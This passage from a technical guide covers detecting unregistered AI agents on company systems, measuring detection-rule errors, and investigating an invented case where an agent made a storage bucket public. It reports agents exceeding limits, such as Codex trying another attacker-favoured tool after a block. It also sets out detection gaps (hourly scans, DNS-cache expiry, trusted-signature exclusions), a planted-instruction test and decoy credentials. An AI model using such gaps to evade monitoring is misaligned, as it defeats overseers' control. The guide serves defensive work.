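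Another weakness, which matters more for linking calls to writes, is that no model chose the synthetic agents' actions. The agents contacted real model services with an invalid key, received an error, and then ran a harmless command that their author had chosen in advance. The test therefore shows that Agent Detector can find programs that contact a model service and run commands. That is close to the claim that one workload made both the call and the write, but the test can't show that a model's reply led to the write.

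None of the nine benign workloads called a model, so the test also leaves out a likely source of false alarms. For example, a build script that runs its usual commands and then calls a model to summarise the errors would look like an agent under Agent Detector's rule.

### How quickly the evidence disappears

In the main test, Agent Detector ran its first scan within seconds of each agent starting. Its production version scans once an hour, so some of the evidence may be gone by the time it scans.

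If a provider has no address range of its own, Agent Detector can identify the connection only while the provider's name is in the computer's DNS cache. Canale and Soulis tested four such providers three times each, using agents that each kept one connection open and scanning every 15 seconds for six minutes. All 12 connections stayed open to the end, but the detector couldn't identify any of them after 295 seconds. For Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq, identification lasted between two and five minutes. For OpenAI, whose DNS answers last at most a minute, it lasted 55, 10 and 0 seconds in the three runs. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open to such a provider.

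Many agents also connect to a model only now and then. One synthetic agent called a model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. Canale and Soulis scanned it 40 times at random moments over about seven minutes, and the detector reported it 15 times, or 38% (95% interval 23% to 54%). The detector calls a program a probable agent only if it catches the connection and a shell command at the same moment, which happened in 4 of the 40 scans.

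If such an agent worked for one hour a day, about one hourly scan a day would run while it was working. If those scans fell at random moments in the agent's cycle, the chance of at least one report in a five-day week would be 1 − 0.625⁵, or about 90%. But the timing may not be random. In the main test, the scans came at nearly the same points in every run, and a difference of about a second determined whether the detector found this agent. An agent that starts on the hour and finishes within ten minutes could go undetected every day if the scans run at half past.

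Periodic scans also miss agents that start and finish between scans. Because of this and the gaps for WSL 2 and unlisted relays described earlier, a laptop with no findings may still have agents.

Continuous logging would close part of the gap. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule that flags any process that looks up a model service's name and then starts a shell, even if the process runs for only five seconds. They didn't test the rule, and it would presumably also flag a build script that asks a model for a summary.

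### The intrusion that Sysdig attributed to an agent

Outside a test, an investigator may have only a record of the commands. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion on 10 May 2026 that ended with the theft of an internal database. Sysdig recorded the intruder's commands but reports no records of calls to a model. Clark still concludes, for four reasons, that a model-driven agent composed the commands as it went.

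| Sign in the commands | Why Clark attributes it to an agent | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a table that Clark says nothing on the machine had pointed to | An agent guesses from general knowledge of similar software | An earlier command had asked for a list of tables |
| A comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do" | A prepared script has no reason to contain a passing thought | A person pasted a block that a model had written |
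| Separators between results, limits on output and hidden error messages | Another program had to read the output | A careful person wrote the commands for unattended use |
| Values from earlier output in later commands | An agent reads each result before it acts | A script extracted the values, or a person copied them |

Clark accepts that speed and parallel sessions are common in sophisticated scripts, that any one of the formatting habits can appear in a script written by a person, and that a script with enough parsing could reuse its own output. His argument relies on the combination of these signs. But the formatting habits tend to occur together, because someone who writes commands for unattended use has reasons to adopt most of them, so five such habits are much weaker evidence than five independent signs would be.

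The guessed table name is weaker evidence than Clark suggests. In his timeline, a command to list the table names ran eight seconds earlier, so either an agent or a person could have read the name in the output.

The comment is better evidence. It would be odd in a prepared script, and Clark argues that a person couldn't have left it while working from six network addresses at intervals of less than a second. In the same passage, however, he writes that a new block of commands arrived about every ten seconds, and the five blocks he timestamps came 8 to 22 seconds apart. A person pasting a model's suggestions could keep up that pace. The changes of address don't rule out a person either, since Clark attributes them to an intermediary service that spread the traffic automatically.

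Morin, also of Sysdig, says a person prompting a model during an attack leaves noticeable breaks in the timeline, whereas an agent doesn't pause. She says the May intrusion had no hesitation between steps. But Clark's timeline has 48 minutes between the end of the first session and the next stage, although in his text he describes a similar gap as four minutes. He thinks the intruder was moving stolen credentials from one set of tools to another, which sounds like something a person might do.

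Together, the signs make it likely that a model wrote the commands during the last two minutes of the intrusion. They are weaker evidence that nobody chose or pasted those commands, and they provide little evidence about who directed the earlier stages.

A later Sysdig case provides a stronger kind of evidence. Clark (2026), in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, reports that an error message returned to the intruder contained a planted instruction, and that the intruder's software acted on it by requesting the address it referred to. This tests whether the software acts on text it reads. How strong the evidence is depends on the instruction's wording, which Clark doesn't give. A simple program that follows every link would also request an address, but it wouldn't carry out an instruction that it had to understand.

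A company could try a harmless version on its own unidentified service, with the owner's agreement. For example, it could file a test ticket with an instruction to reply with the sum of two numbers written out as words. If the right answer appeared seconds later, with nobody at work, a model almost certainly read the ticket. If nothing happened, the test would prove little, because a well-designed agent should ignore instructions that aren't part of its task.

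Signs in text also become less reliable once people know about them, since anyone can type a comment that sounds as if a model wrote it. Morin raises the same problem for traces left by prompts in attack scripts, asking how long it will be before attackers fake them.

### Four ways a person can be involved

A person may still be involved in what a confirmed agent does. Four cases are worth separating because they lead to different conclusions about who decided on a write.

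| Case | Source of the model call | Source of the write | Record that distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person pastes model output | Her browser or chat application | Her own session | Chatbot traffic from her computer, then a write from her browser or terminal |
| A person approves each action | The agent | The agent, after a wait | An approval for that exact action |
| A person starts an agent | The agent | The agent | A start command or task assignment by that person, with no approval for the write |
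| An event starts an agent | The agent | The agent | A schedule, webhook or other trigger just before the run |

Pasting from a chatbot is the hardest case to prove, because companies rarely record what people copy. The best evidence is a stored chatbot reply that matches the text written to the system, along with process records showing that Ruth's browser made the change and that no agent was running. An agent that operated her browser could leave a similar record, so the analyst should also check for automation software.

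The style of a text is evidence of who wrote it, but it can't establish whether an agent or a person submitted it. *AgenTag* (2026) tested whether coding agents can be recognised from their work and found that pull request descriptions and commit messages were nearly as informative as all the evidence combined, while code was the least informative. Patterns such as Copilot's habit of opening with a commit called "Initial plan" remained after the researchers removed the agents' labels. But a description written by an agent has the same style whether the agent submits it or a person pastes it in.

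An analyst can find out whether a person or an event started an agent on a laptop by tracing the process lineage back from the write. If the chain leads to a terminal in a user's logged-in session, that user probably started the agent. If it leads to the task scheduler, a timer did. A running process alone doesn't show that a person started an agent, because Canale and Soulis found background services on their test laptop, belonging to Claude Desktop and Codex, that ran whether or not anyone was using the applications.

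In the cloud, the equivalent evidence is whatever started the function. If the ticketing system sent Ruth's function a webhook at 10:41 and the bucket policy changed at 10:42, a new ticket probably started the run. The customer who wrote the ticket triggered the agent, but didn't know it could change a storage bucket and didn't operate it in any useful sense. Ruth wrote the service and gave it the permissions, perhaps months before, and may have been asleep when it ran.

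One agent can switch between assisting a person and acting autonomously within an hour. A developer might start a coding agent, approve its first two commands and then let it run the rest without asking. Analysts should therefore classify each write rather than the agent as a whole.

Reports on the JadePuffer attack show how easily a lack of human approval can be mistaken for a lack of human involvement. Sysdig described the attack as an extortion operation driven end to end by a language model, and some coverage said it ran without any human oversight. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* corrected that account after Clark's interview with another outlet. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, cites an analyst at the security company Expel who says a human operator still directs the model.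 Morin's later post says a person pointed the agent at a target and the agent did the rest. On that account, JadePuffer was an agent started by a person. Sysdig's evidence concerned the technical steps, and the lack of visible human decisions between them didn't rule out a person having set the goal.

### What an approval record has to contain

An approval record can be the clearest evidence of a person's involvement, but only if it shows that a person agreed to this particular write. It should contain:

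- the exact action and settings that the person was shown, or a hash of them
- the account that approved it and how that account signed in
- the times of the request and the answer
- whether the person answered this request or an earlier rule allowed it automatically

Standing approvals are easy to overlook. If Ruth once told an agent always to allow a certain command, a log may list every later use as approved even though she never saw those requests. When the log doesn't show whether she answered each request herself, the response times can help. An answer 50 milliseconds after the request almost certainly came from software. Forty answers at two-second intervals could have come from a person, but she is very unlikely to have read forty bucket policies in that time.

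An approval counts only for the action it covers. When Ruth connects an application through OAuth, she agrees to let it use her access, but she doesn't approve a change to a particular bucket. When a colleague merges an agent's pull request, the record is useful evidence that he approved the code because GitHub checks his account. It doesn't show that he knew what the deployment pipeline would do with the code afterwards.

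Where the approval is stored also matters. Agent Detector shows employees a notice about the company's AI policy and logs an event when they accept it. Canale and Soulis warn that this event doesn't prove the employee read the notice, because any process running as the employee could write it. At most, it shows that some code ran under the employee's identity. An approval that a coding agent stores on Ruth's laptop has the same problem, since the agent usually runs with her permissions and could create or change the entry.

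For important writes, a company should therefore collect approvals in a separate system that the agent can't write to. Before the agent changes a bucket policy, for example, that system could show Ruth the new policy and prompt her to confirm it with a security key. It would then release a credential that works only for that change. An agent that had only her ordinary password or token couldn't supply the confirmation, and the analyst could compare the approved policy with the one recorded in CloudTrail.

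A missing approval record is informative only if the agent should have produced one. Ruth's service never asks anyone for permission, so the analyst should expect no approval record. If its code had required an approval before every bucket change and the approval system had been working that morning, a missing record would suggest that something had bypassed the check or that another program had made the change.

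## Measuring the errors of a detection rule

An analyst can check a single write by hand, but a company with thousands of workloads needs a rule that makes the same checks automatically. Any rule will miss some agents and flag some software that isn't an agent. The security team should measure how often each error happens before it relies on the alerts.

### The rule

This rule looks for unregistered agents that make writes without a person's approval:

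```
every 5 minutes:
  for each successful write W from the past 24 hours:
    P = the workload that used W's credential
    if P is unknown:
        list W as "untraced"; go to the next write
    if P is in the register of approved agents:
        go to the next write
    if no log covers P's model calls:
        list W as "calls not recorded"; go to the next write
    C = P's model calls that ended within the matching window before W
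    if C is empty:
        go to the next write
    if a person approved exactly this write:
        go to the next write
    if the approval log is unavailable:
        label the alert "approval unknown"
    raise an alert on P, or add W and C to P's open alert
```

The rule needs five inputs, and it should never treat a missing input as a "no". If the gateway's log fails for an hour, the rule will find no model calls in that hour, and an agent's writes will look the same as a script's.

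| Missing input | What the rule should do |
|---|---|
| A system's record of writes | Report the system as not covered |
| The link from credential to workload | List the write as untraced |
| The workload's model calls | List the write as "calls not recorded" |
| The register of approved agents | Use the last good copy and give its date in the alert |
| The approval log | Raise the alert, labelled "approval unknown" |

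In Ruth's case, CloudTrail identifies her function, which isn't in the register, so the rule could flag the bucket change if it also had the times of the function's individual model calls, for example from a gateway. It would probably list the ticket edit as untraced, because her personal token identifies her, not the function.

An alert means that an unregistered workload called a model and wrote to a business system soon afterwards. It doesn't show that the model's reply led to the write.

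### Building the test

The team needs cases where it already knows the right answer:

| Group | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless test agents | An agent that labels an empty bucket or comments on a test ticket | Alert |
| Behavioural twins | The same program, connected to a package index instead of a model | No alert |
| Ordinary automation | A job that restores settings from a fixed file and has a model summarise its log | No alert |
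| Known human work | Volunteers who edit tickets for two hours, some with a chatbot open, and note what they did | No alert |

A real model should choose the test agents' actions, because an agent that follows a fixed list of commands is a script. The agents should also differ in where they run, how they reach the model and whose credentials they use. If they are all cloud functions with their own roles, the test will make the rule look more accurate than it is.

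The twins are fairly easy for this rule because they never call a model. The job that summarises its log is much harder. It calls a model and writes without approval, so the rule will flag it whenever the model call and the write fall within the window. The team should include several such jobs and count each alert on them as an error.

The team should then divide the cases into a tuning set, which it uses to choose the matching window and any exceptions, and a scoring set, which it doesn't use until the rule is final. All the writes by one program belong in the same set. Otherwise, an exception written for one nightly job would improve the score on that job's other runs, and the team wouldn't learn how well the rule works on new jobs.

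If a result from the scoring set leads to a change in the rule, that case becomes a tuning case and the team needs to replace it in the scoring set. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the test programs behind their two corrections are no longer a fair test, but they still count them in Agent Detector's scores. Their scoring script prevents another mistake by blocking attempts to combine runs that used different versions of Windows, the detector or its endpoint list.

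An AI coding agent was running their tests, which caused another problem. When a test program started an MCP server, the detector attributed the server to the coding agent, which was in fact an ancestor of the server's process. They fixed this by starting each program through a short-lived launcher. A company that uses an agent to run its tests could easily make the same mistake and count that agent as a detection.

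### 36 true alerts and 39 false ones

Suppose the company has 2,000 workloads, of which 40 are unregistered agents that write to business systems. If the rule has 90% recall, it flags 36 of them. Its false-positive rate is the share of the other 1,960 workloads that it flags. At a rate of 2%, the rule raises 39 false alerts, so fewer than half of its 75 alerts are correct.

precision = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts) = 36 / (36 + 39) = 48%

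| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36 | 39 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 2 | 95% |

The rule raises so many false alerts because innocent workloads outnumber agents by 49 to one. In a test with 40 agents and 40 innocent workloads, the same rule would raise only about one false alert and have a precision of about 98%. A team should therefore calculate precision from its own numbers of agents and innocent workloads rather than copy the figure from a balanced test.

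A false-positive rate should be given with the period it covers, because 75 alerts might be manageable once but not every day. If the 2% is a daily rate and the false alerts fall on workloads at random each day, the rule will flag about 45% of the innocent workloads, or roughly 890, at least once in 30 days. If the same 39 jobs cause the false alerts every day, the team can investigate them once and record what they do.

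Over the 12 months to June 2026, the security company Sophos reviewed 86 customer cases tagged for AI involvement. It confirmed 34 as adversarial use of AI, a precision of 40%. Of the rest, 25 involved harmless developer tools and 27 only happened to contain an AI keyword. This figure is a rough guide to precision in practice, since Sophos was looking for attacks, not unregistered agents.

If a rule flags none of n innocent workloads, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is roughly 3/n. The team would need about 150 clean results to support a claim that the rate is below 2%, and about 3,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.1%. This company doesn't have 3,000 workloads, and checking the same ones every week wouldn't provide independent evidence. It would be more practical to run the rule silently on everything for a few weeks, investigate every alert and report the precision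 directly.

That approach reveals false alerts but not missed agents. In the example, four agents are among the 1,925 workloads without an alert, and thoroughly checking a random 200 of those workloads would have only about a 36% chance of finding any. Planting test agents is a better way to estimate recall, although finding 36 of 40 would still be compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 76% to 97%.

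### Evidence that could reduce false alerts

To cut false alerts from 39 to two, the rule needs evidence that separates agents from programs that merely call a model. The best candidate is a stored model reply that specifies the action, because a reply that only summarises a log won't specify a write. The rule could also require the same pattern of calls and writes over several tasks, or look for runs in which different replies led to different actions.

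Each requirement will make the rule miss some real agents. Suppose requiring a matching reply removes 37 of the 39 false alerts, but the company stores replies for only 70% of the agents the rule had caught. The rule then raises 25 true alerts and two false ones. Precision rises to 93%, but recall falls from 90% to about 63%. Requiring several tasks would miss an agent that makes one write a month, or delay its alert for months.

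The team can avoid much of this loss by using the extra evidence to rank the alerts. It reviews alerts with a matching reply first and puts those without a stored reply in a second queue. It drops an alert only when it has the replies and none of them specifies the write.

Exceptions for trusted software can also lower recall. *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints*, a rule for Windows and macOS published by the security software company Elastic, flags scripting tools and unsigned programs that look up a model service's name. Its list of programs to watch includes `node.exe`, which runs JavaScript, but version 6 excludes any program with a trusted signature from the OpenJS Foundation. The official Windows copy of `node.exe` normally has that signature, so the rule would miss an agent that runs on it.

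Canale and Soulis made a similar trade when they stopped Agent Detector from flagging a harmless loop of Git commands. The correction can make the detector miss an agent that reaches its model through a relay set in the user's permanent settings, unless other evidence identifies the connection.

### Coverage by system and place

A single recall figure can hide a system where the rule finds nothing. To measure coverage, the team can have test agents make a known number of writes in each system and from each place where agents run, then count how many get through each step. These results are made up:

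| 20 test writes of each kind | Recorded | Traced to the workload | Model call found | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS settings, from a cloud function | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| GitHub pushes, from laptops | 20 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| Jira edits, from a function with an employee's token | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Slack messages, from a vendor's agent | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate is 34 of 80, or 43%, but it means little because it depends on how many writes of each kind the team chose to test. The rates for the separate steps are more useful. The rule fails to trace 17 of the 20 Jira writes, so giving the function its own Jira account would help, while better records of model calls wouldn't.

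These figures count writes, while the base-rate example counts workloads. The rule finds an agent that makes ten writes if any one of them raises an alert, so the share of agents it finds can be higher than the share of writes. The two shares will be close when the same gap affects all of an agent's writes.

Between tests, the team can track, for each system, the share of real writes that end up on the "untraced" and "calls not recorded" lists. If the untraced share for GitHub jumps from 5% to 40% in a week, a log export may have broken.

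### Late logs

The rule can't raise an alert until it has both the write and the model call. The delay therefore depends on the slower of the two logs, plus a wait of up to five minutes for the next run.

Sam Cox of Tracebit, which sells decoy resources for detecting intruders, measured a week of CloudTrail deliveries in the company's accounts. *How fast is CloudTrail today?* (Cox, 2023) reports an average delay of about two and a half minutes, with 99% of entries arriving within slightly more than five. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours. In a quiet region, nearly every entry took five minutes. Cox suggests that AWS starts a five-minute timer at the first event and delivers the batch when the timer ends, which would explain why events in busy regions arrive sooner on average.

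Office software can take much longer to make its logs available. Google gives a lag of a couple of minutes for administrator events in Workspace, but tens of minutes and sometimes a couple of hours for Calendar events. michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data* quotes Microsoft as saying that audit records for Teams are typically available after 60 to 90 minutes, though this is not guaranteed. An alert on a Teams message could therefore come an hour and a half after an agent posted it, however often the rule runs.

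A badly designed rule can miss late records altogether. Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules* explains how this happens when a rule runs every five minutes and searches only the past five minutes. If an event occurs at 10:04 and its record arrives at 10:06, the 10:05 run is too early to find it. The 10:10 run searches only from 10:05 onward, so it misses the event too.

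Microsoft's solution is to search back seven minutes but keep only events that arrived in the last five, which avoids duplicate alerts. With two logs, the rule should require only that the later record in each pair is new. If the model call arrives at 10:44 and the write at 10:48, a rule that requires both to be new will never match them. The pseudocode above avoids the problem by checking a full day of writes on every run, which is simpler but uses more computing time.

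To choose how far back to search, the team can calculate each record's delay by subtracting its event time from its arrival time, then find the 95th and 99th percentiles of the delay for each log. Microsoft publishes a short query for this. An average would be misleading, because a few very late records may be the ones that matter.

### When one write should be enough

Some writes, such as making a storage bucket public, turning off an audit log or granting administrator access, are so dangerous that the team should alert on them without waiting for a matching model call. The team should look for the model call during the investigation. The alert should also cover registered agents, since an approved agent can make a bad change.

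Low precision can be acceptable when a real alert would prevent far more harm than it costs to check a false one. Suppose checking an alert costs $100 in staff time, and a prompt response to an exposed storage bucket of invoices would prevent $50,000 of harm on average. Alerting is then worthwhile if at least one alert in 500 is real. A changed ticket priority would usually do much less harm, so alerts for it would need much higher precision.

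These alerts can also use Microsoft's rules that run every minute on newly arrived events, with a two-minute delay instead of the usual five. These rules don't speed up CloudTrail's delivery of entries, so the company may also need a faster feed.

Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud AI agent was modified* describes an alert that fires when someone changes an AI agent in a company's AWS or Google Cloud account. After a 30-day training period, the product rates an ordinary change as informational and an unusual one as low severity. These low ratings seem sensible, because most such changes are probably routine maintenance.

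### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake key that gives no access and raises an alert when anyone tries to use it. Decoys work without a record of model calls and don't depend on timing, so they can catch some agents that the main rule misses.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested it on agents running on small local models in an isolated lab. The agents were asked to export protected records from a mock service. In the main experiment, a debugging page leaked the real key, no longer existed, or returned a decoy key, with 20 sessions for each version.

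| Debugging page | Sessions that exported the records | Sessions that used the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | No decoy |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | No decoy |
| Returns a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak was enough to stop the export. The decoy also made it possible to identify and block the agent that had tried it. The rate of 19 out of 20 is high, but the task told each agent which pages to look at, so each was very likely to come across the decoy.

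Decoy placement seems to matter a great deal. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi put decoys in a backup file and an old interface while the debugging page still leaked the real key. In both sessions with those decoys, the agent took the real key and never touched a decoy.

That result doesn't fit the simplest way to calculate a decoy's chance of success. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) assumes that an intruder picks at random among m real credentials and k decoys that look the same. If the detector misses a share β of the decoys that the intruder takes, the chance of detection is:

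k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

If an agent picks one credential at random from six real ones and two decoys, and the rule misses 5% of decoy uses, the chance of detecting the agent is about 24%. But an agent that has already found a working key doesn't pick at random, so the chance could be close to zero. It could also be much higher if a decoy is where the agent expects to find a key.

Harmless agents can also use a decoy. In one of Ghifiardi's later trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the decoy and lost its access. In another, the legitimate agent saw the decoy and did not use it. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with a reversible measure, such as a 15-minute block.

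Tracebit's *AI Agent Detection* says that any unsanctioned agent that touches a decoy "announces itself". Even if every touch raises an alert, a company still wouldn't know how many unsanctioned agents will touch one. Ruth's service probably never would, because it already has all the credentials it needs. Decoys are better suited to finding agents that search for extra access, perhaps after an attacker has misled them. They also can't show that a model was involved, since a person or script could use the same key.

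### Published rules and their error rates

Few published detection rules come with measured error rates, and the measurements cover only parts of the problem.

| Detector or rule | What it looks for | Measured errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Detector | Programs that contact a model service, plus other signs of an agent | Yes, with 12 agents and 9 benign workloads on one laptop |
| Horikawa and colleagues' commit detector | Commits that resemble an agent's | Yes, with 33% precision on unfamiliar repositories |
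| AgentSight | Actions that match a model's reply | No false-match rate |
| Elastic's endpoint rule | Scripting tools and unsigned programs that look up a model service | None |
| Palo Alto Networks' alert | A change to an AI agent in a cloud account | None |
| Kale's thresholds | High request rates and use of several services | None |

None of these tests the full combination of a model call, a write, a missing registration and a missing approval. A company that adopts the rule given at the start of this section should treat it, too, as a proposal until the company has its own results.

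The thresholds in the last row come from *AI Agents Are Exceeding Permissions at Scale* (Kale, 2026). They include one identity making more than 100 requests a minute for over 30 seconds, and one identity contacting more than three services within 60 seconds. Ruth's service could make all four of its writes within a minute without reaching the second threshold, because it uses a different identity in each system. An ordinary integration with one shared account could easily exceed it.

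Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* contains real data from customers' computers, but it doesn't give an error rate either. It covers seven days in June 2026 and shows which rules blocked actions started by coding agents. Counted per machine, 56.2% of the blocks came from rules against stealing credentials. In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse, then tried another such tool when Sophos blocked the first. To turn the data into a false-positive rate, Sophos would also have to report how many machines ran agents without triggering a block.

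Kale advises adjusting the thresholds after the first week. That should reduce false alerts, but the rule may also miss more agents, so the team should rerun its planted test agents after every change.

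## Investigating an alert and writing the finding

Even with a well-tuned rule, someone has to investigate each alert and write down what happened. In this invented example, Ruth's company now has a model gateway that gives each program its own key. For 14 days, the gateway keeps the part of each reply that specifies an action. Ruth got a key from a self-service page, but nobody added her function, "ticket-helper", to the register of approved agents. At 10:50 UTC on Monday 14 September 2026, the rule raises an alert because the function called a model and then changed the policy on the bucket that holds customers' invoices.

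### Stopping the harm without losing the evidence

The new policy lets anyone on the internet read the invoices, so the analyst can't leave it in place while she investigates. She saves a copy of it, restores the previous policy and notes the time, because her own change will also appear in CloudTrail. She then sets the function's concurrency limit to zero, which stops new tickets from starting it but keeps its code and settings. Deleting the function might have destroyed the best evidence of how it decides to change a bucket.

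Next, she saves the records that could disappear soonest:

| Record | How she could lose it | What she saves |
|---|---|---|
| The function's code and settings | Ruth uploads a new version | The code package, its hash, the settings and the triggers |
| The ticket, message and pull request | Someone edits or deletes them | Copies of each, with their histories |
| GitHub's push events | GitHub keeps them for seven days | All events for "build-bot", with token hashes |
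| Model replies | The gateway deletes them after 14 days | Every call made with the function's key |
| The function's own log | Its owner can delete it or shorten its retention | The whole log |
| CloudTrail entries | Event history covers 90 days | All entries for the role, the function and the bucket |

On a laptop, she would start with the running processes, open connections and DNS cache, some of which last only minutes.

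The function's settings contain Ruth's Jira token and the token for "build-bot", so the saved copy needs as much protection as the original. Someone should replace both tokens after the analyst has recorded their identifiers. For every file the analyst exports, she notes the time and the search she used, calculates a hash, and stores the file where neither she nor Ruth's team can overwrite it. She exports several weeks of records as well as those from the morning of the alert, because she will need to know what the function normally does.

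### Putting the records on one clock

Arranged by time, the records for the ticket look like this:

| Time (UTC) | Source | Identity in the record | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:41:12 | Jira | A customer | Creates a ticket about an invoice |
| 10:41:14 | Function's log | "ticket-helper" | Starts after a webhook from Jira |
| 10:41:19 | Gateway | The function's key | Reply selects a higher ticket priority |
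| 10:41:20 | Jira | Ruth | Priority changes from Medium to High |
| 10:41:27 | Gateway | The function's key | Reply selects a message to the on-call channel |
| 10:41:28 | Slack | "support-helper" | Message appears |
| 10:41:46 | Gateway | The function's key | Reply selects a pull request |
| 10:41:50 | GitHub | "build-bot" | Pull request opens |
| 10:42:05 | Gateway | The function's key | Reply selects a new bucket policy |
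| 10:42:07 | CloudTrail | Role "support-tools" | AWS accepts the new policy |
| 10:42:11 | Gateway | The function's key | Reply selects no further action |

The gateway logged the reply containing the bucket policy at 10:42:08, one second after the change. The analyst found from the gateway's time-synchronisation record that its clock was three seconds fast that morning, so she subtracted three seconds from the gateway's times in this table.

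It matters that the correction came from that record. If she had tried different corrections until every reply came before its write, she would have been assuming the link she was testing. Without an independent measurement, she would have had to report that the order of the reply and the write was uncertain.

### From the role to the function and from the reply to the change

The CloudTrail entry for the bucket change lists "ticket-helper" as the resource that received the credentials. The deployment log shows that Ruth uploaded the current code on 2 September, and the hash of that upload matches the package the analyst saved. The analyst has therefore traced the change to one piece of software whose code she can read.

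There were five model calls in under a minute, so timing is weak evidence and she compares content instead. She puts the policy from the gateway's record and the policy from CloudTrail into the same format, and they match exactly. Most of the matching text proves little because the old policy was already in the prompt, but the statement that opens the bucket to everyone first appears in the model's reply.

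The code can change the bucket by carrying out an action from a model's reply or by restoring the policy from a fixed file, which it does every night at 02:00. The analyst must rule out a restore before she can conclude that the reply led to the change.

She then checks whether a person approved the change. The company has no approval system for this function, and the code doesn't show the model's replies to anyone or wait for an answer. The model produced the statement that opened the bucket only seconds before the change, so nobody could have reviewed it, even if someone had once agreed that the service could alter bucket policies.

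The analyst also interviews Ruth and, before showing her any records, asks her what the service does. Ruth says she was in a meeting at 10:42 and had forgotten that the service could change the bucket. The analyst records both points as Ruth's statements. The logs are consistent with her being in a meeting, but her calendar wouldn't prove she was there, and no log could confirm what she had forgotten.

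### Four other explanations

An analyst who finds a matching reply should test the other plausible explanations before she stops investigating. For each one, she should decide in advance which record would settle it and what each possible result would mean.

| Other explanation | Record that would decide it | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Another program used the role "support-tools" | The `credentialsIssuedTo` value in the CloudTrail entry | AWS issued the credentials to "ticket-helper" |
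| The nightly restore happened to run at the same moment | The scheduler's run history and the fixed policy file | The last run was at 02:00, and the file doesn't open the bucket |
| A person approved the change | An approval record for this exact policy or, if there is no approval system, the code | The code has no approval step |
| Someone used the function's credential elsewhere | AWS's request ID in the function's log | The ID matches the one in CloudTrail |

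Someone could have started the restore job by hand at 10:42, and the scheduler's history might not include that run. The policy file is useful because it shows that the job would have restored the old policy rather than opened the bucket.

The last test works only because Ruth's code logs AWS's responses, including their request IDs, as developers often do while debugging. If someone had copied the credential and used it from another machine, that request's ID would not have appeared in the function's log. Without logged IDs, the analyst would have to compare the addresses and client software of every request made with the same access key, and might miss a copied credential used from another cloud function.

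She can conclude less about the ticket edit from the same tests. Ruth's Jira token also works in any script on her laptop, and the company's plan doesn't include the log that would show the address. The new value, "High", isn't distinctive. The timing is better evidence than usual, because the edit came eight seconds after the customer created the ticket. Ruth could hardly have read and changed the ticket that quickly, but another script could have. Connection records from her laptop could rule out a script there, but not one elsewhere.

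For the pull request, the analyst hashes the "build-bot" token from the function's settings and finds the same hash in GitHub's audit log. The other three programs that use the account have their own tokens. Someone could have copied the function's token, but they would also have needed the model's reply, because the changed lines in the pull request match it.

### Altered and missing records

The finding depends on the logs, so the analyst checks who could have changed them. The company had turned on CloudTrail's log file validation, which provides signed digests that reveal whether anyone altered or deleted a log file after delivery. The files pass the check. Ruth can't write to the gateway's log, but she can delete the function's log, and the function's code determines what goes into it. The analyst therefore relies on the function's log only for the start time and request ID, which she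 can compare with records from other systems. She also searches CloudTrail for attempts to stop the trail or delete the function's log, and finds none.

For each gap, the investigator notes whether a record never existed, expired, or should exist but doesn't. The company never collected Jira's user activity, so she can't infer anything from the missing address about who edited the ticket. If the gateway had recorded only four calls when the function's code required five, she would need to find out whether the gateway had failed or the function had reached a model by another route.

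The analyst should describe unsuccessful searches just as carefully. The company hadn't turned on CloudTrail data events, which would have recorded reads from the bucket, so she can report only that its logs would not show a download. Writing "no sign that anyone downloaded the invoices" could give customers false reassurance. The invoices were public from 10:42 until she restored the policy at 10:58, and the company should assume that someone may have read them.

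### Possible, probable and established

A single grade for the whole incident would hide differences between the writes, so the analyst grades each claim separately. These are reasonable minimum standards for the claim that a model's reply led to a write:

| Grade | Minimum evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | The workload could have made the write, it was using a model in the same period, and no record contradicts the link | An earlier change to the bucket |
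| Probable | The workload is the most likely source of the write, its calls are traceable to it, and the write fits a stored reply or a timing pattern well above chance. An alternative may remain open if it is clearly less likely | The ticket edit |
| Established | Records that the workload couldn't forge tie it to both the call and the write. The action and its distinctive settings match a stored reply, the evidence excludes all four other explanations, and the clocks and logs pass their checks | The bucket change |

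The exported CloudTrail records show that the function also changed the bucket's policy earlier, at 14:20 on 3 August, before the company had a gateway. The model provider has only an hourly total, which confirms that Ruth's key was active between 14:00 and 15:00, and Ruth has since replaced the code. The analyst can establish that the function made this change, but it is only possible that a model's reply led to it.

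"Established" means that the evidence meets the standard and no other explanation the analyst could identify still fits, though the claim isn't certain. A second analyst should grade the claims from the saved records without knowing the first analyst's grades. If they disagree, the finding should use the lower grade until they find out why.

A grade of "possible" justifies keeping the logs and searching further, but not disciplining an employee or telling customers what caused an incident.

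### A model finding

If the analyst wrote that "Ruth's agent exposed the invoices", a reader couldn't tell what the logs contained and what she had concluded from them. The phrase also treats the software, the team that maintains it and the person who should answer for it as one thing. A better finding keeps them apart:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Observed | At 10:42:07 UTC on 14 September 2026, AWS accepted a policy that let anyone read the bucket "customer-invoices". CloudTrail identifies the function "ticket-helper" as the holder of the credentials. At 10:42:05, after a clock correction of three seconds, the gateway recorded a model reply to the function's key that specified the same policy. AWS's request ID for the change is also in the function's log. |
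| Inferred | The model's reply led to the change (established). The function acted on the reply without anyone reviewing the policy (established). |
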